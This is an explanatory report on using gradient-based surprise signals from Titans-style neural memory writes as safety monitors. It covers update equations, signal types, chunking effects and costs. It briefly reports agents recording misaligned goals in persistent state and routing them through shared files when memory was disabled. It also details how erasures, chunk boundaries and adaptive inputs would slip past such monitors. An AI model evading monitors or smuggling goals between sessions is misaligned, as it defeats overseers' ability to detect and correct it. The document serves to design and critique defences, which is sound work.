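# Surprise and gradient signals in neural memory writes as safety monitors

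## What is a memory write, and why might someone monitor it?

A neural memory is a part of an AI model, either a small network or a single matrix of numbers, that changes while the model is in use. Most current language models have no such part. Their internal numbers stay fixed after training, so a user's text affects the answer to that user but does not change the model. A model with a neural memory stores what it reads by changing some of its own numbers, and each change is a memory write. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a paper from Google Research, describes a design in which the size of each write depends on "surprise", roughly the mismatch between a new input and what the memory already holds.

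The model must compute surprise to write to memory, so an operator could use that value to pick out writes that a person should check or the system should refuse. The idea is attractive mainly because it seems to require little extra computation. However, searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that uses the surprise signal of a Titans-style model as a safety monitor. The available evidence comes from related systems and from reasoning about how the memory updates itself.

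### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training means finding good values for them. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss.

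For example, a network with a single weight *w* might answer an input *k* with the product *wk*. If *w* is 2, the input is 1 and the desired answer is 5, the squared-error loss is (2 − 5)² = 9. Its gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) × 1 = −6, where the minus sign means that raising *w* would reduce the loss. A step of one tenth of the gradient's size raises *w* to 2.6 and cuts the loss to 5.76. If *w* had been 5, the gradient would have been zero and *w* would not have changed. A real memory has far more weights, but this example shows the relevant behaviour: the weights change a lot when the network's answer is badly wrong and not at all when it is right.

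### Memory held in weights

In a conventional network, the weights stay fixed after training. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes networks in which one part changes the weights of another as each input arrives. The changing weights ("fast weights") act as short-term memory, while the "slow" weights that control them usually stay fixed after training. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learnable versions of this arrangement in the early 1990s, and it has become popular again partly because it is closely related mathematically to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

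Fast weights typically store associations between keys and values, which are both lists of numbers. The key serves as an address and the value as the content. In the simplest scheme, the memory is a matrix. To write, the model multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the resulting table to the matrix. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a query, and a query that resembles a stored key returns something close to the matching value. If an empty memory stores the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), the query (1, 0) returns (3, 5) and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

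This scheme handles corrections badly. Storing a new value (1, 1) under the same key would make the memory return the sum, (4, 6), instead of (1, 1). Many later designs therefore write only the error, which is the difference between the new value and what the memory currently returns. In the example the error is (−2, −4), and adding it in full leaves exactly (1, 1). *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) illustrates why corrections matter with an agent that sees an object in a pantry and later sees it moved to a bedroom. Thousands of words later, a useful memory has to return the bedroom. Titans also writes in response to error, but it uses a small multi-layer network instead of the matrix and adds rules for momentum and forgetting.

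Test-time training updates some of a model's weights, here its memory, by gradient steps on the input it receives during use. Outer training, done beforehand, sets the weights that determine how these inner updates work, including how the model forms keys and values and how large a step it takes. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Universal Test-Time Training* that the two optimise different quantities. Outer training serves the model's task, such as predicting the next word, whereas the inner loss measures only how well the memory associates keys with values. This matters for anyone hoping to use the inner loss as a safety instrument, because no term in it refers to truth, harm or what the user wants.

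### How long a write lasts

How much harm a bad write can do depends heavily on how long the memory lasts. Some memories last for one request. Cai and colleagues' system resets its fast weights to their learned starting values between sequences, so a bad write can spoil the rest of one document but doesn't carry over to the next.

Other memories last for a user's session. *Parametric Session States Recover Retrieval Intent without Replaying History* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the history of a long interaction into a small set of weight changes that a frozen model can load and unload. When the user asks for something vague, such as "the previous configuration", the system loads the changes, generates a search phrase, unloads them and answers from the documents it finds. An offline process writes this memory, so the method is only loosely related to Titans, but it shows that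 a session memory can affect what a system retrieves. On 262 test sessions, the correct memory led to the target documents about 31 percentage points more often than a memory taken from the wrong session. A corrupted memory could misdirect repeated follow-up requests, although a reader could still inspect the documents behind each answer.

The longest-lived memories persist across sessions or serve several users at once. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps a constant-size set of weight changes for each user, updates it after every session and merges it into the model before answering. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) train a two-million-parameter controller to handle each incoming event about a user, keeping stable facts, updating revised beliefs and letting passing details expire. On their simulated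 user histories, it reached 86% of an oracle's performance. They aim for accuracy, but since the controller already processes every event, it would be a natural place to add a safety check.

The Titans update rule fits any of these lifetimes, since an operator can discard the altered weights after a request or save them. (The "persistent memory" in the Titans paper is a different thing, a set of parameters that stay fixed during use.)

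The longer a memory write lasts, the greater the risk. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep state between tasks, explains why by comparing them with agents that reset. The designer of an agent that resets can reason about one episode at a time and conclude that the agent behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. That reasoning fails when state persists, because a poisoned record can enter during one ordinary interaction and take effect long after the attacker has left. Filtering the later prompt doesn't help, since the poisoned record is already in the stored state.

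A harmful memory write can persist, and if the memory is shared, the harm can also reach others. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination that spreads through shared memory stores and messages between agents. In one simulation it covers, by Gu and colleagues, an input that defeats a model's safety training passed through populations of up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. Those agents did not share a neural memory, so the simulation is evidence of how far contamination can travel, but not of whether weight changes would carry it equally well.

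Repair is also harder when the memory consists of weights, which is a reason to catch a bad write before it happens. An operator can find and delete a line of text, but a fact in a neural memory is spread across many weights that also encode other facts. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists deleting single facts and tracing outputs to their sources among the tasks at which a Titans-style memory fails. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes memory inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than external stores. Ding and colleagues found that the weight-updating systems they examined leave no audit trail and cannot detect a poisoned update. Only 27 of the 435 works in their corpus offer any form of rollback. An operator who saved a copy of the whole memory could restore it, but would lose every legitimate write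 made since.

A lasting memory write can also weaken the evidence from earlier safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, adversarial reviews and external approvals for one exact set of weights. Resetting the memory returns the model to the state that testers examined, but a lasting write changes that state, and a service with a separate memory for each user ends up running as many variants as it has users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour if it keeps learning, which weakens any regime built mostly on testing before release. The paper suggests monitoring after deployment as one remedy, but leaves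 open what the monitor should measure.

### The proposal

One candidate is a write signal, which is any number read from the update process. The basic one is the magnitude of the gradient of the memory's loss on the current input. This gradient is called momentary surprise. Two other write signals are write size and cumulative drift. Write size is how much the memory actually changes after step size, momentum and forgetting are applied. Cumulative drift is the distance between the memory's current weights and an earlier saved state. A monitoring hook is a point in the computation where software reads a write signal and compares it with a threshold.

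The proposed monitor would add little computation beyond summarizing the gradient's magnitude and making a comparison, because the system already computes the gradient. A second model that reads every input would need a full computation of its own. The gradient is also available before the weights change, so in principle the system can hold a suspect write instead of trying to remove it afterwards.

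It is much less clear whether the number identifies the writes a monitor should flag. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google post for general readers, gives the example of a memory that is summarising a financial report when a picture of a banana peel arrives. The gradient is then very high, which marks the input as "important or anomalous". The difficulty for a monitor is that a high gradient doesn't show which of the two it is. Surprise raises an input's priority for storage, and the monitor would treat the same surprise as grounds for suspicion. A rule that blocked every surprising write would stop the memory from learning what it exists to learn, so the proposal depends on harmful writes standing out among surprising ones.

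A bank that holds unusually large card payments faces a similar problem. Suppose it holds every payment above £400 until the customer confirms it. The amount is the signal, £400 is the threshold, and the hook is the moment when the bank's software checks the amount before releasing the money. Out of 1,000 payments, 10 are fraudulent. The rule stops 58 payments, of which 8 are fraudulent and 50 are honest. Two measures describe how well it does:

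- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 50 out of 990, or about 5%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that concern harmful cases, here 8 out of 58, or about 14%.

Both figures describe the same rule. The second means that six calls in seven go to honest customers, even though the first looks respectable. This happens because honest payments are much more common than fraud. The rule also misses two thefts under £400. In a neural memory, harmless writes correspond to the honest payments, and a write signal corresponds to the payment amount.

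False alarms can waste a reviewer's time, and they can also harm the system being monitored. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that correct themselves during use, where the same stream of errors is used both to make the corrections and to monitor them. The statistical guarantee meant to limit false alarms failed in this setting, and a false alarm could trigger a response that damaged the part of the system that learns. These were not Titans models, but the setup closely resembles the one proposed here.

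### What a monitor might look for

The most obvious thing to monitor for is hostile input, text that someone has planted for the memory to absorb. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) notes that a model that takes in new information quickly could more easily be steered toward false or harmful beliefs through targeted data injection. A careless attacker might cause a conspicuous jump in surprise, but an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses how the detector works, would try to choose inputs that avoid one.

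Harm can also build up without an attacker. *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses language models that may lose some of their safety behaviour as they are trained on one subject area after another. After each round, its monitor measures how often the model refuses 200 held-out test prompts, and starts a short course of repair training if the refusal rate has dropped by more than a set fraction from its original level. This behavioural check requires 200 extra answers each time, whereas a write signal would take almost no extra computation. But slow erosion may involve no single write worth flagging, so cumulative drift, or a comparison with a frozen reference (a copy of the model or memory that receives no updates), is better suited to detecting it than momentary surprise.

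The remaining target for monitoring is a model that steers its own learning by producing or selecting material that will shape its later behaviour. The closest evidence concerns memory stored as text and files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports on agents that received misaligned goals and could record them in persistent state for a later agent to pursue, even when the later agent ran on a different model. Some of them passed the goals on through shared files when the dedicated memory interface was switched off. Nobody appears to have shown the same behaviour with memory held in weights, but there is a possible route. In one version of Titans, the memory stores the output of the model's attention layer, which has already combined the new input with material retrieved from the memory, so earlier writes influence the content of later ones.

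## What does a Titans memory compute when it writes, and which signals can be read off?

A Titans memory runs a short series of calculations on each piece of text it reads, and an operator could record the result of any of them. The choice matters because some results stay at zero while the memory changes a lot, and another can be high when the memory doesn't change.

### The update rule

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In the design by Behrouz and colleagues, two matrices learned in outer training turn that list into a key *k* and a value *v*. The memory *M* takes the key and returns an estimate of the value, *M*(*k*). The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the actual value:

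ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

The double bars stand for the norm, or length, of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, the list (3, 4) has norm 5.

The model then calculates ∇ℓ, the gradient of this loss, and uses it in two steps. The subscript *t* counts tokens.

*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ ∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ) *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*S* is the momentum term, a fading sum of recent gradients. The memory's new weights are its old weights, shrunk by some fraction, plus *S*. Three gates control the process, and the model calculates each of them afresh from the current token:

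- The step size *θ* sets how strongly the current gradient counts.
- The momentum gate *η* sets how much of the previous *S* carries over. A value near 0 drops it, which is useful when the text changes subject, and a value near 1 keeps nearly all of it.
- The forgetting gate *α* sets how much of the old memory disappears. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it loses everything it held before this token.

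The update includes momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and without momentum the memory would then miss whatever followed them. When Behrouz and colleagues removed forgetting from their memory module, its accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%. A monitor that reads only the gradient therefore misses two parts of the update that have a large effect on what the memory stores.

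The gates also don't depend directly on the memory's error. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), which proposes a faster version of this kind of update, states that its model predicts the gates from the input, independently of the memory's state, and learns to do so only from the language-modelling objective. A large step size therefore means that large steps on similar tokens helped the model predict text during outer training, and doesn't indicate whether the token is safe to store.

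### Every token causes a write

In Titans, the gradient of every token, large or small, is multiplied by *θ* and enters *S*. The equations contain no cut-off for unsurprising tokens. If the gates are equal, a mildly surprising token causes a small write and a very surprising one causes a larger write. Popular accounts can give the impression that the memory stores only what surprises it. For example, Behrouz and colleagues write in their post for general readers that the model "can safely skip memorizing" a word it expected.

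Titans has no built-in "surprise" event that software could log, and its training doesn't define a gradient value at which a write becomes unusual. An operator who wants an alarm therefore has to set the threshold.

The original paper is also confusing where it describes surprise as the model's gradient "with respect to the input". That gradient would measure how the loss changes when the token changes. The equations need the gradient with respect to the memory's weights, because the model adds the result to those weights and the two must have the same shape. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) write the same update and explicitly mark the gradient as taken with respect to the memory.

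The distinction matters for monitoring hooks because standard software can return either gradient. Suppose the memory is a matrix of zeros and the value is (3, 4). The gradient with respect to the weights is large, because changing the weights would reduce the error. The gradient with respect to the key is zero, because an empty memory returns zeros whatever the key is. A hook that reads the key gradient could therefore show zero when the weights need the largest change.

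### What the gradient's size measures

For the simplest memory, a single matrix, the size of the gradient has an exact meaning. The gradient is a table with one entry per weight:

∇ℓ = 2(*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

Each entry is one number from the doubled error, 2(*Mk* − *v*), times one number from the key. The norm of a table built this way is the product of the norms of the two lists. Titans scales its keys to length 1, so the key drops out:

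‖∇ℓ‖ = 2‖*Mk* − *v*‖

Momentary surprise in a matrix memory is twice the memory's error in recalling the value. The factor of 2 is a convention. In an appendix, Behrouz and colleagues put a ½ in front of the loss, which cancels the 2, so a threshold of 8 without the ½ corresponds to 4 with it.

This error is measured in a space that outer training created, so it cannot reflect any difference between two inputs that both projections discard. The reading also depends on the scale of the values, because the paper describes normalising the keys but not the values. With an empty memory, a value of (30, 40) gives a reading ten times higher than (3, 4) does, although the memory has failed equally badly on both. Two models, or two layers of one model, may use different scales, so a threshold tuned on one has no obvious meaning on the other.

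This error measures how far the memory's output for the current token's key is from that same token's value. It differs from the improbability of the next word, which is what people usually mean when they say that a text surprises a language model. In "The capital of France is Paris", the last word is easy to predict, but an empty memory's error on it is as large as the value itself, and the gradient is high.

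Low surprise also need not mean that the memory has processed the content before, as a simplified version of Titans shows. Suppose we leave out the activation function, the normalisation and the small convolution that Titans applies when it forms keys and values, and suppose the key matrix is invertible. Then one fixed matrix converts every key into its value. A memory that had learned this matrix would show zero surprise at any text, including text that no language model would predict. The full design breaks this exact relationship. Pan and Behrouz make a related point when they call key-value reconstruction a surrogate for useful memory.

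Titans normally uses a memory with two or more layers, where the size of the gradient tracks the error less closely. For example, suppose a memory with two weights, *a* and *b*, returns *a* × *b* × *k*, where the key *k* is 1 and the correct value is 5. If both weights are 0.1, the memory returns 0.01 and its error is 4.99, but the gradient's norm is only about 1.4. If both weights are 2, the memory returns 4 and its error is 1, but the norm is about 5.7. The worse answer has the smaller gradient because the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other.

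In a deep memory, a small gradient could mean that the memory already stores the item, or that it has reached a flat region where small changes to its weights barely reduce the loss. An operator can tell these cases apart by also recording the loss, which the system has already calculated.

### Five signals from one update

The update yields five signals. The three basic write signals are the gradient norm, ‖∇ℓ‖; the write size, ‖*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁‖; and the cumulative drift, ‖*M*ₜ − *M*₀‖, where *M*₀ is the saved state. The other two are computed between the gradient and the write. The gated gradient, *θ*‖∇ℓ‖, is the momentary surprise after the step-size gate scales it, and the size of the momentum term, ‖*S*‖, also includes recent gradients.

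A short run with a matrix memory shows how far they can diverge. The memory starts empty and the step size is 0.125 unless the table gives another value.

| What happens | Gradient norm | Gated gradient | Momentum term | Write size | Cumulative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A new item arrives with key (1, 0) and value (3, 4) | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2. An item arrives that the memory already recalls perfectly; *η* = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
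| 3. The same familiar item arrives again; *η* = 0 and *α* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 4. The item from step 1 returns; *θ* = 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2 the memory keeps storing the item from step 1, even though the current token produces no surprise. If the momentum gate stayed at 0.5 and only familiar items followed, half of the first item's total write would happen after step 1. An alarm on the gradient would flag the right token but understate its effect. The later writes would show up in an alarm on the momentum term or on write size, but it would attribute them to tokens that didn't cause them. The delay also means that a system that blocks the write at step 1 but leaves that gradient in *S* will still store part of the item at step 2.

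At step 3 the memory loses everything it held. The gradient norm, gated gradient and momentum term are all zero, because the loss plays no part in forgetting. Of the five signals, only write size is large. The gradient would reveal the erasure later, but only if the lost item came up again. This is a serious gap for a safety monitor, because deleting a stored instruction or warning could do as much harm as planting a false one.

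Cumulative drift returns to zero at step 3 because the memory is back in its initial state. An operator who checked drift only before step 1 and after step 3 would conclude that nothing had happened. Drift is most useful for detecting slow erosion, but it can also rise steadily over a long, harmless document, so its size alone does not distinguish damage from learning.

The gradient norm gives a false alarm at step 4. It is as high as it was at step 1, but the step-size gate is closed and the memory doesn't change. The gated gradient avoids this false alarm, but it doesn't account for momentum or forgetting.

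Of the five signals, write size comes closest to showing whether a token changed the memory, but even a large change to the weights may have little effect on what the model does. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the architecture and ran a test in which they froze everything except the memory's weights. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy had moved only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the frozen part's keys and values may not have suited the changing memory. Pan and Behrouz also froze the original model, but they trained the added components to make the memory's output useful to it, and accuracy on a long-document reading test rose from 23.9% to 40.5%. The effect of a write on behaviour thus depends on outer training, which none of the five signals measures.

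### Repetition, one token at a time and in chunks

The signals also depend on when the system reads them. Suppose the item with key (1, 0) and value (3, 4) arrives four times in a row. The memory starts empty, the step size is 0.125, and there is no momentum or forgetting.

If the memory updates after every token, the first gradient norm is 10. Each write moves the memory a quarter of the way towards the correct value, so the error falls from 5 to 3.75 and the second gradient norm is 7.5. The third is 5.6 and the fourth is 4.2. A threshold of 6 would flag the first two presentations but not the last two, which account for 36% of what the memory stores from the sequence. If the system blocked the flagged writes, the memory would stay empty and the gradient norm would be 10 for all four presentations.

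Updating after every token is slow because each gradient has to wait for the previous write, so the processor can't work on many tokens at once. Behrouz and colleagues therefore split the text into chunks and calculate all the gradients in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began. In a chunk of four, all four presentations of the item give a reading of 10. Their combined write moves the memory by exactly (3, 4), so the reading drops to 0 at the fifth presentation instead of declining gradually.

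The readings also depend on where the chunk boundaries fall. If a boundary falls between the second and third presentations, the readings are 10, 10, 5 and 5. With a threshold of 6, the four tokens then raise two alarms, compared with four when they are all in the same chunk. An extra word earlier in the document is enough to switch between the two alignments.

Longer chunks can produce surprise unrelated to novelty. Eight presentations in a single chunk would write (6, 8), twice the correct value, and surprise on the ninth would then be 10 again. Outer training should produce step sizes that avoid this on typical text, but heavily repetitive input may not be typical.

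In practice, chunks are much longer than four tokens. *TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 to 64 tokens as the usual range for deep memories. Pan and Behrouz, who add a Titans-style memory to Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, use chunks of 512 to 2,048 tokens and update the memory once per chunk. A 512-token chunk holds several hundred English words.

The chunk length affects how soon an alarm can be raised. In Pan and Behrouz's system, the update calculation starts only once a chunk is complete, so a suspicious token at the start of a 512-token chunk gets no reading until 511 more tokens have been processed. The reading still comes before the write, so the system can keep the content out of the memory. However, blocking the write doesn't stop the model from using the text through attention. Only the first four layers limit their attention to the current chunk. The remaining layers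 can attend to the whole preceding context, so the text can still influence the output during the wait and in later chunks. Pan and Behrouz also describe a faster variant that combines the gradients of several chunks, which would make the wait longer.

Some designs allow even less time to stop a write. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* places Titans among methods that take gradients at the start of a small batch but still give each token its own updated memory state. One token's write can then affect the model's output on the next token in the same batch, so a hook must act before the system calculates those states. If a design changes the memory only at the end of a chunk, the hook can wait until then.

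Chunking also reduces resolution if the operator records one number per chunk. Suppose that one token in a chunk of 64 has a gradient norm of 10 and the other 63 each have a norm of 1. The average is 1.14, close to the 1.0 of an ordinary chunk, while the maximum is 10. The norm of the chunk's total gradient can also hide large individual gradients, because gradients can cancel. If an empty memory receives the values (3, 4) and (−3, −4) under the same key, the two gradients each have a norm of 10 but add up to zero. The memory does not change, and the operator cannot tell from this norm that the text contained two strongly conflicting claims.

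The remedy is to keep a reading for each token within the chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* aims at faster training, but it supplies a formula that helps here. The formula combines the step-size, momentum and forgetting gates into one coefficient per token, which is the exact weight of that token's gradient in the memory at the end of the chunk. Multiplying this coefficient by the token's gradient norm gives the size of the token's contribution to the write. In the table's example, if three familiar tokens followed the surprising item in the same chunk with the momentum gate at 0.5, the item's contribution would be 2.34, compared with the 1.25 it writes on its own turn. This measure includes the delayed writes that a token causes, but it leaves out erasure, since forgetting acts on what the memory held before the chunk.

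An operator can get better resolution by running the model with shorter chunks, but the model may then predict text less accurately. Li and colleagues found that a Titans model with 550 million parameters, trained on chunks of 64 tokens, predicted text best when it also ran on chunks of 64 and did worse with smaller ones. They recommend a short additional round of training to adapt the memory to finer chunks.

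Designers often have reasons to use larger chunks. Pan and Behrouz found that accuracy on two long-document tests improved as chunks grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and Di Nepi and colleagues also got better results from larger chunks. Neither group was considering monitoring, and the chunk sizes that suited their tasks would make an alarm coarser and later.

### What the readings cost

One argument for these signals is that they add almost no overhead, and this is nearly true for each token's gradient norm. However, a chunked system never produces the gradients one by one, because the write requires only their weighted sum. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, each token's gradient has 4,096 entries, so keeping every gradient for a 512-token chunk would mean storing about 2.1 million numbers.

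*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows how to compute the norm of each example's gradient without computing the gradient itself. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, one example's gradient is a table formed by multiplying each entry of the input by each entry of the error signal that reaches the layer's output during the backward pass. The gradient's norm is therefore the input's norm times the error signal's norm. In the example above, the input is the key (1, 0) with norm 1, and the error signal is (−6, −8) with norm 10, so the gradient norm is 10. For the 64-by-64 layer, the method needs 128 numbers per token instead of 4,096.

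For *m* examples and *n* layers of width *p*, Goodfellow's method adds operations proportional to *mnp*, while the backward pass needs operations proportional to *mnp*², so the relative overhead shrinks as layers get wider. Running a separate backward pass for every example would roughly double the number of operations and take far longer in practice, because processors are efficient only when they handle many examples together.

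A deep memory needs one such product per layer. The operator squares the products, adds them and takes the square root to get the norm for the whole memory. If the memory has other adjustable parts, such as normalisation layers with their own weights, each needs its own formula. A model may also have many memories. Pan and Behrouz attach a separate three-layer memory to each key-value head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) in the first four layers of the model, so an operator would have to decide how to combine their readings.

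Sometimes a monitor needs the gradient norm for a span of text, such as one user's message inside a longer chunk. Multiplying two norms doesn't work for a span, because the gradients of its tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares every pair of tokens instead, using memory that grows with the square of the span's length. The paper reports that this method saves memory traffic only when twice the square of the span's length is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. For a 64-by-64 layer the limit is about 45 tokens, and for longer spans it is better to calculate the full gradient.

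Of the other signals, the gated gradient needs one extra multiplication. Measuring write size requires keeping the old weights until they have been compared with the new ones, and measuring cumulative drift requires a saved copy of the memory for each user or session the operator tracks. These demands are modest for a small memory if the signals are computed once per chunk. Computing them for every token would take far more work, because the system would have to construct all the intermediate memory states that chunking exists to avoid.

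How much work the hook takes in practice depends on the low-level code. Graphics processors run programs called kernels. A fused kernel performs several operations without writing the intermediate results to main memory, which is faster but can make those results unavailable to a hook. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* points out that an earlier chunked method already produces the error signal for each token, uses it to form the total gradient and then discards it. Calculating a norm just before the signal is discarded would take little work, but someone has to write the calculation into the kernel.

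Gray and colleagues did this for normalisation layers, with a kernel that returns each example's gradient norm during the ordinary backward pass without slowing training. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for a Titans memory. Li and colleagues note that the specialised kernels for matrix memories do not carry over to deep ones, and that deep memories often use less than 5–10% of a processor's peak computing speed because moving data is the bottleneck. Under that bottleneck, a little extra arithmetic adds almost no time, but saving extra data for a monitor could slow the system noticeably.

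Acting on a signal can be harder than computing it. To generate text quickly, Pan and Behrouz record a fixed sequence of processor operations and replay it for each token, with a separate recording for tokens that complete a chunk. This second recording is a natural place to add a monitor because it runs only when the memory is about to change. But a fixed sequence cannot easily pause for a decision. The system would have to either build the threshold into the arithmetic, for example by multiplying the write by 0 or 1, or leave the recorded sequence whenever a write needed review.

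## Do other memory architectures expose the same signal?

Titans is one of several designs that store associations in weights. The meaning of a write's size depends mainly on whether the design's update rule compares the new value with what the memory already holds. Operators can read a signal much like momentary surprise from designs that make this comparison, but in other designs write size carries no information about novelty.

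### Additive and error-correcting rules

The simpler rule is additive. For a matrix memory *M*, a key *k*, a value *v* and a step size *β*, each token changes the memory by

Δ*M* = *β* *vk*ᵀ

The error-correcting rule, or delta rule, puts the recall error in place of the value:

Δ*M* = *β*(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ

If keys have length 1, the size of the change is *β*‖*v*‖ under the additive rule and *β*‖*v* − *Mk*‖ under the delta rule. The first expression doesn't depend on the memory *M*, while the second is the recall error of a Titans matrix memory multiplied by the step size *β*. Suppose *β* is 1 and the memory returns (3, 4) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 0) for the key (0, 1).

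| What arrives | Additive write size | Delta-rule write size |
|---|---|---|
| The same value, (3, 4), under the same key | 5 | 0 |
| The value (3, 4) under the unused key | 5 | 5 |
| The opposite value, (−3, −4), under the first key | 5 | 10 |

In an additive memory, a repeated fact, a new fact and a contradiction can all give the same reading. An operator could compute the error separately, with an extra memory read per token, but the model doesn't use that error in its own update.

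As *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) shows, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 add each new association to a fading memory, while DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) write the memory's prediction error instead. Gated DeltaNet and KDA also let old content fade, so, as in Titans, they can lose an item without producing any error.

In those three delta-rule designs, *β* sets both how much old content the model removes and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses separate erase and write gates. With 1.3 billion parameters, it had the best overall results among the recurrent designs that Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared. For a monitor, however, separate gates weaken the link between familiar content and small writes. Suppose the memory already returns (3, 4) for an item and the same item arrives again. With both gates fully open, the write is zero. With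 only the write gate open, the model adds the value a second time, and with only the erase gate open, it deletes the item; either way, the write has size 5. But an operator could read the erased and written amounts separately and set an alarm for targeted deletions.

Delta-rule layers can also give more precise readings within a chunk, where Titans gives repetitions identical readings. The chunked algorithm in Gated DeltaNet-2 accounts for earlier writes in the same chunk by solving a small system of equations. The paper's equations imply that one intermediate result holds each token's exact error, measured against the memory as it stood after the previous token. Those readings would not depend on where the chunk boundaries fall.

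A familiar item produces a small write only if it arrives under nearly the same key as before. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) stored an old value and then a new one under the same 128-number key, adding random noise to the key before each write. The score was the similarity of the memory's output to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With a step size of 1, the delta rule scored 0.999 without noise, 0.384 at a noise level of 0.10 and 0.128 at 0.20. The additive rule stayed near zero throughout because it gives the later value no extra weight.

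In the same setup, at a noise level of 0.10, two noisy copies of a key have a cosine similarity of only about 0.44 (1 would mean the same direction). Storing the same value under both would then produce a second write 56% as large as the first. If a paraphrase shifts the key that far, a monitor would register familiar content as mostly new.

### Error correction in trained models

The formulas describe idealised rules, and released models often add steps that change what the gradient measures. Hu examined three trained checkpoints of TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP, two designs that update their memory by test-time training. Both use a squared error, but they first normalise the memory's output by subtracting its mean, dividing by its spread and applying a learned scale and offset. Hu split the resulting gradient into one part from the memory's current prediction and another from the target value.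 On average, the norm of the prediction part was 0.25 to 0.32 times the norm of the whole gradient. Because the two parts can partly cancel, this ratio isn't the prediction part's share of the gradient.

Hu then removed the prediction part while two of the models read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the 760-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from 12.77 to 13.15, or about 3%. Rescaling each token's gradient to its original size made little difference. Stopping all memory writes raised perplexity to 54.18, more than four times the original. Results were similar in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

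These models clearly depend on their memory writes, but the 3% figure does not measure the whole value of error correction. The part of the gradient that Hu left in place still depends on the memory's contents through the normalisation, so removing the prediction did not make the rule additive. The test also used a single book, which may have been in the training data. No facts in the test changed partway through, so we still don't know how well these models replace an outdated fact.

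Normalisation also makes it harder to set a threshold. Hu's formula divides the gradient by the spread of the memory's raw output. If that output doubled, the normalised prediction and the loss would stay the same, but the gradient would halve. The same error would therefore produce a smaller gradient in a memory whose outputs had grown. An operator would need to check which loss the code actually uses and measure its gradient on real text, as Hu recommends, before treating the gradient as a measure of surprise.

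### Is it memory, or linear attention?

Some researchers doubt that these layers memorise anything in the ordinary sense. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that a broad class of test-time-training layers amounts to a learned version of linear attention. Standard attention keeps every earlier key and value and weights each value by how well its key matches the current query, whereas linear attention keeps only a running sum of value-key tables, the additive memory described above.

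The evidence comes mainly from two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. Taking more inner gradient steps during use lowered the memory's loss but made the models worse at their tasks. The researchers also retrained both designs with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that each write raised the memory's loss. With this change, LaCT's perplexity on language was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version, and ViTTT's accuracy at classifying images was 79.6%, compared with 79.3%. Reading the memory with the key instead of the query also changed little. If the layers worked by storing values and looking them up, all three changes should have had different effects.

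Liu and colleagues also prove that, when the memory's final layer is linear and has no added constant, its output has the form of linear attention. Each token contributes an "effective value", which is the step size times the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the memory's output. The effect on the word "surprise" depends on which loss goes into this expression:

- LaCT and ViTTT use a dot-product loss, which rewards outputs that point in the same direction as the value. The effective value is then *v* times a constant. The final layer's write doesn't measure any mismatch, and "surprise" is the wrong name for it.
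- Titans uses a squared error. The effective value is then proportional to *v* minus the memory's current output, so the mismatch is still there under another name.

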